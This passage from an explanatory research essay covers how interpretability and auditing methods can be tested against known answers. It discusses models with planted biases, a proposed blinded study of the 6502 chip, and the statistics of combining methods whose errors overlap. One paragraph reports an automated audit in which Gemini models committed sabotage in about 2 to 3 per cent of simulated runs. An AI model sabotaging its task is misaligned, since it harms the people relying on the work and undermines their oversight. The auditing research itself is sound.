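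Short, narrow training can also damage a model in ways that make auditing harder. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of these models using the logit lens, which translates a network's internal activity into the words it would produce. The behaviour was easier to read in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Blending a behaviour into ordinary training and preserving a model's abilities both make the model more realistic, but they seem to affect auditing differently.

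Wang and colleagues also planted biases in medical reasoning, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, and had an AI agent audit 163 models. The agent did better when a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79), which means that much of its success depended on reading what the model wrote. Internal tools helped the agent find a racial bias, but steering towards honesty made an age bias harder to find. Models with the racial bias revealed more when they had kept more of their medical knowledge, whereas models with the gender bias revealed less when they had kept more of their conversational ability. These are only correlations, but they give little support to a general rule that realistic models are easier or harder to audit.

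Researchers can also audit models without planting anything. *Gram* (2026) describes an automated audit of Google's Gemini models in 17 simulated situations that gave them a reason to commit sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 per cent of runs, in many cases apparently because they were overeager to play a role or reach a goal. This behaviour arose without anyone planting it, but with no answer key, nobody can tell how much the audit missed.

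According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether tools that help find planted behaviours also help with natural ones. The paper instead measures how much a tool improves an agent's predictions of what a model will do. Researchers can check these predictions by running the model, without planting a behaviour.

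## How to test a combination of methods against a known answer

Analysts who don't know the answer could use several methods to study a system whose mechanism someone else knows. This would be a better test than either a blind audit or the study by Jonas and Kording. The earlier cases suggest what such a test needs.

### Designing the test

The answer key should cover several levels of the system. If it listed only the transistors each game needs, the lesion study would get a perfect score, because it found those transistors. The key should also include modules, such as which latches form a register and in what order, and algorithms, such as how the chip adds with a carry. Each level needs its own score, because otherwise a method could do well by identifying thousands of parts without identifying a single procedure.

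With such a key, researchers can score a proposed mechanism directly instead of relying on faithfulness, which can be misleading. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits from language models and from Gupta and colleagues' networks with known circuits. It tested whether the more faithful circuit in each pair also matched the whole model's answers more often on new inputs. Among circuits that four automatic methods had found in language models, the more faithful circuit matched those answers less often in 13 to 24 per cent of pairs.

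The result depended heavily on what replaced the activity outside the circuit. On a task about completing a range of years, the score ranked the worse of two deliberately altered circuits higher in 4 per cent of pairs when the replacement came from other inputs, but in 53 per cent when it was zero. The comparison is an imperfect test of mechanism, because Geng and colleagues also measured matching answers with the rest of the network patched, and different mechanisms can give the same answers.

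The experimenters should be able to control the system's behaviour and vary it widely. The Atari games were too broad to isolate any one operation. A task that is too narrow can also hide parts, like gate H in the one-bit adder. The chip should therefore run programs that differ in a single operation, each with many different numbers.

Keeping the answer from the analysts is harder. The 6502's netlist and manuals are public, and language models were probably trained on text about them. Organisers could disguise the chip or use an unfamiliar one. *HWRE-Bench* (2026) has AI agents look for eight planted defects by comparing a chip's netlist with its specification. One agent passed 3 of 5 valid runs on the plain netlist and 8 of 13 on versions disguised in three ways, which is too few runs to show whether the disguises mattered. Agents are still useful for such tests because they can start again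 with no memory of their last attempt.

Analysts should commit to their claims before anyone scores them. Jonas and Kording could choose the most interpretable of 150 correlations, and a blind analyst with the same freedom could find a match for almost any story. Analysts should also list what they already know. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that more than three thousand studies may have presented existing knowledge as new discovery through circular reasoning. The chip's datasheet assigns the clock signal to a pin, for example, so finding that signal should not count as a discovery.

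Some of the systems should contain nothing to find, because methods can produce findings even then. The auditors wrongly flagged three normal models, and random networks yielded readable features. A test should also include very simple methods for comparison, in case an accident in how it was built gives away the answer. Brouillard and colleagues describe artificial datasets in which anyone could recover the order of causes and effects just by sorting the variables by their variance. A sophisticated method that did well on those data might only have been using the same shortcut.

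Finally, a combination that works on one system should also work on others. Third-person sampling gave strong clues in the original hidden-objective audit but almost none in the replication. Wang and Kording tested their causal method on transistors it had not been trained on, but these were on the same chip. Jonas and Kording suggest that findings should transfer across chips, as they should across animals in neuroscience.

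### How much agreement is worth

To score a combination, each method has to judge the same list of claims. Suppose that three methods judge 1,000 claims about a chip, of which 100 are true. Each method accepts 80 per cent of the true claims and 20 per cent of the false ones. A single method therefore accepts 80 true claims and 180 false ones, and the probability that an accepted claim is true is

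80 / (80 + 180) = 0.31

Now suppose that the methods' errors are independent. This means that, once we know whether a claim is true, one method's verdict doesn't help us to predict another's. All three accept a true claim with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, and a false one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. They agree on 51.2 of the 100 true claims and 7.2 of the 900 false ones, so the probability that a claim they all accept is true is

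51.2 / (51.2 + 7.2) = 0.88

If the methods share all their errors, they always give the same result, so the second and third add no evidence and the probability stays at 31 per cent. Agreement alone doesn't show whether the methods share their errors.

Most real cases probably lie between these two. The table also includes two intermediate cases, one in which the methods share a single result on a random tenth of the claims and one in which they share it on a random half. In both, their results on the remaining claims are independent.

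| Claims with a shared verdict | True claims all three accept (of 100) | False claims all three accept (of 900) | Chance that an agreed claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 7 | 88% |
| One in ten | 54 | 24 | 69% |
| Half | 66 | 94 | 41% |
| All | 80 | 180 | 31% |

Even a little sharing between methods therefore lets many more false claims pass all three, and this is easy to miss if we compare the methods only in pairs. With independent errors, any two methods both accept 36 false claims. When the methods share a tenth of their verdicts, that number rises only to 50, but the number that all three accept more than triples. The chip's spike words similarly showed weak correlations between pairs and strong effects across the group.

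The scorers should therefore keep the full table of verdicts, with one row for each claim and one column for each method. They can then count how often each combination of methods is wrong together and compare that with the count expected if the errors were independent. This comparison requires many claims. With only 100 claims, 90 of them false, we would expect 0.7 joint false acceptances from independent methods and 2.4 from methods that share a tenth of their verdicts, and a single test could not reliably tell these apart. The claims also need to concern different circuits, because eight claims about the eight copies of one circuit may provide little more evidence than one claim.

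True claims that all the methods reject need the same treatment. In the example, three independent methods would all reject only about 1 of the 100 true claims, while three that make the same errors would all reject the same 20. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports errors for three methods on 16 of Gupta and colleagues' networks. Missed connections made up between 72 and 81 per cent of each method's errors. If the methods missed the same connections, combining them cannot recover those. The error totals don't show whether they did. Two of the methods made the same average number of errors on 11 networks, but they could have missed different connections.

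*Theoria* (2026) lists the errors of three automated checkers of written reasoning, problem by problem. At least one checker was wrong on 15 problems, but all three were wrong on only two. The paper concludes that combining the checkers could recover 87 per cent of the errors. That is an upper limit, because reaching it requires knowing which checker to believe on each of the other 13 problems. A majority vote would still be wrong on any problem where two of the three checkers were wrong.

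The paper also measures overlap by dividing the number of problems on which two checkers were both wrong by the number on which at least one was. The results ranged from 0.14 to 0.36, which the paper calls low because checkers that were wrong on exactly the same problems would score 1. But when errors are rare, independent errors would usually give a value close to 0. Two checkers that were each wrong on 10 of 100 problems would both be wrong on about one by chance, an overlap of roughly 0.05. Even a value of 0.14 could therefore reflect some shared weakness.

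Errors are more likely to coincide when methods share data or assumptions. Maps of depression may have this problem because they all use one connectome. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) found a similar pattern in trained models, whose errors overlapped less the more their training methods differed. This is a reason to combine a lesion method with a recording method rather than combine two kinds of recording analysis, though only the table of verdicts can show whether their errors differ.

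### Beating the best single method

Requiring all three methods to agree also rejects more true claims. In the example with independent errors, it loses almost half of them, while a single method loses a fifth. A majority vote accepts about 90 true claims and 94 false ones, so it finds more true claims than any single method and makes about half as many false acceptances. But three methods take more effort than one, so a combination should be compared with its best member given the same total effort.

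Biologists who infer gene networks have compared combinations of methods with single methods for years. They record the activity of thousands of genes and try to infer which genes regulate which, a task that resembles Wang and Kording's. Marbach, Costello and colleagues (2012), in *Wisdom of crowds for robust gene network inference*, ran a blind assessment of more than 30 methods on bacteria, yeast and simulated data. No single method was best on every dataset, but an average of 29 methods did about as well as the best single method, or better, on each.

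That result depended on which methods went into the average. In *Harnessing Diversity towards the Reconstructing of Large Scale Gene Regulatory Networks*, Hase, Ghosh and colleagues (2013) added nine more methods and compared several ways of combining methods on three of the same benchmark networks. The table gives the overall scores, where higher is better.

| Prediction | Score |
|---|---|
| Best single method | 40.3 |
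| Average of all 38 methods | 30.2 |
| Each link's highest rank from any of the 38 | 10.4 |
| Average of the ten best methods | 56.2 |
| Each link's highest rank from any of the ten best | 74.9 |

Hase and colleagues attribute the poor results of combining all 38 methods to weak methods that gave high confidence to many false links. Trusting whichever method is most confident works well when all the methods are good, and very badly otherwise. But they picked the ten best methods for each network using its answer key, which nobody has for an unknown network. They suggest choosing methods by testing them on a known network whose data look similar.

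Choosing the best single method with the answer key would also be unfair, because it would favor the single method over the combination. *Towards a Rigorous Assessment of Systems Biology Models* reports that in an earlier competition, combining the predictions of the second- and third-place teams beat the second-place team's alone, but combining the winner's predictions with other teams' did worse than the winner's alone. A researcher with a new network would not know in advance which team would win. The fairest comparison selects both the single method and the combination on one system, then scores them on another.

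The competition on language-model circuits shows why the amount of computation matters. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the area under the faithfulness curve, averaged over three combinations of model and task. The best existing method and an average of three similar gradient-based methods both scored 1.59. A learned mask that started from the best method's scores reached 1.75, and averaging all four methods gave 1.83. Two thirds of the improvement therefore came from adding one different method, before any averaging.

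The mask also took more computing time than the gradient methods. Mondorf and colleagues trained it for 1,000 steps on each task and searched for good settings, and the gradient methods needed neither. Using the same computing time for a longer search for the mask alone might have closed the remaining gap.

### Lindsay's case for unknown mechanisms

Lindsay warns that knowing the answer can steer the analyst. She also argues that test systems with tidy answers encourage methods that find only tidy mechanisms, while brains and trained networks may work in ways nobody has thought of. She considers trained networks a better stand-in for brains than a microprocessor, because their units add up weighted inputs in parallel, roughly as neurons do.

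She proposes to apply each method to many trained networks with different designs and tasks, and to grade every attempt on a scale of four outcomes:

1. The analysis gives no result, or one that nobody can interpret.
2. It gives some intuition, but nothing precise enough to act on.
3. It leads to a clear new experiment, but the experiment does not confirm the idea.
4. It leads to a new experiment, and the experiment confirms the idea.

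Her example is a network that classifies handwritten digits despite different kinds of visual noise. A form of dimensionality reduction might separate its activity into components for the digit and components for the noise. If so, removing the noise components should make the network more accurate, which would put the method in the top category for this network. If the digit and the noise remained mixed, the method would stay in the bottom category. A table of results for many methods and networks would show researchers where each method tends to work.

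Lindsay wants researchers to choose the methods and networks in advance and report every result, so that failed analyses don't go unreported. *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, a later journal paper, also argues for testing neuroscience's methods on artificial networks.

Blinding the analysts would answer much of her first objection, since they can't steer towards an answer they don't have. Her second objection is harder to answer. Engineers write the chip's answer key in terms of adders and registers, so a method that looks for regular parts has an advantage it might lose on a network that adds numbers by an unfamiliar procedure. Including chips with unusual designs in the test would help, though people would still have designed them.

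Checking methods against a known answer can also help answer questions that Lindsay's test leaves open, including whether several methods all missed the same parts of a mechanism. Some methods also don't suit ordinary artificial networks. Lindsay notes that rhythms and local field potentials would be difficult to study in them, whereas the chip produces both.

Marbach and colleagues used the two kinds of test together. They estimated that about half of the links in their combined network for the bacterium *E. coli* were correct. They then tested 53 previously unobserved links in the laboratory, and the experiments supported 23, or 43 per cent. This suggests that the estimate was not far off for new links. The experiments could not measure what share of all the true links the network had found, because that requires an answer key.

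### A proposal for repeating the chip study

The protocol proposed below uses the 6502 for practice and unfamiliar chips for the real test.

1. **Prepare the systems.** The organisers design two small processors with new instruction codes. One adds all eight bits of a number together, as the 6502 does, and the other adds one bit per clock cycle. They also make a control chip by randomly rewiring the logic of one processor while keeping its clock. They remove all names from the netlists and shuffle the numbering of the transistors.

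2. **Write the programs.** The organisers write 20 short programs in closely matched pairs. For example, one program adds two numbers where its partner applies a logical AND. The numbers vary at random. Analysts can also put any bytes they like into memory and watch the chip's pins, but they don't get the list of instructions.

3. **Divide the methods.** Separate teams work with the wiring diagram, recordings, lesions and stimulation. The lesion team forces transistors off as well as on and records which outputs change. The stimulation team reverses a part for half a clock cycle and follows the effects. A fifth team can use all four methods and design each experiment to test a claim from another, as Salzman and colleagues did when they used recordings in MT to predict the effect of stimulation.

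4. **Set equal budgets.** Every team gets the same number of simulated clock cycles and hours of work. The four single-method teams submit their verdicts twice, after a quarter of the budget and at the end. The organisers combine the four early sets of verdicts, which together cost as much as one team's full budget, and compare the result with the best single team's final verdicts.

5. **Collect open claims.** Each team writes down how it thinks the chip works, with predictions that could prove it wrong, and seals the document.

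6. **Judge a common list.** Only then do the teams see 1,000 claims, a mixture of true and false ones at all three levels, and accept or reject each. A further group judges the list from the datasheet alone, to check whether the wording gives the answers away.

7. **Score on new chips.** The organisers use the 6502 to choose the rule for combining verdicts and the single method to compare it with. They keep both choices fixed for the new processors. For each level, they report the true claims found, the false claims accepted and the joint errors. On the control chip, they count how many modules and procedures each team claims to have found.

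8. **Test predictions.** Each team predicts the results of programs and faults that it has not seen. The teams then apply the same methods to a neural network trained to add two bytes, and the organisers grade the results on Lindsay's scale.

The computing would be manageable. At the speed of Jonas and Kording's simulator, one computer would take about 39 hours to force each of the 6502's 3,510 transistors on and then off in 20 programs of 1,000 cycles each.

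The common list could contain claims like these:

| Level | Claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Part | This wire carries from the lowest column to the next | With the wire held at 0, 3 + 1 still gives 4 |
| Module | These eight wires hold one number, lowest bit first | Changing only the third wire does not change the number by 4 |
| Algorithm | The chip fetches the next instruction before it finishes an addition | The next instruction's code always arrives after the chip has stored the sum |

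If the first claim is true, holding the wire at 0 should make 3 + 1 give 2, because the lowest column gives 0 and its carry never reaches the next column. Forcing the wire to 1 should make 4 + 0 give 6. An unused copy of the wire would carry the same values, so recording alone could not distinguish the two.

The teams have to make their open claims before they see the common list because the list reveals the hypotheses, which were the hardest part of the original study. If the fifth team judged the list almost perfectly but had never proposed an adder by itself, its methods would be good at testing ideas about a mechanism but poor at suggesting them. Researchers could still use them to test theories from elsewhere. If the team had also proposed the adder on both new chips, and found none on the control, that would be much stronger evidence that the combination can discover a mechanism without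 being told about it.
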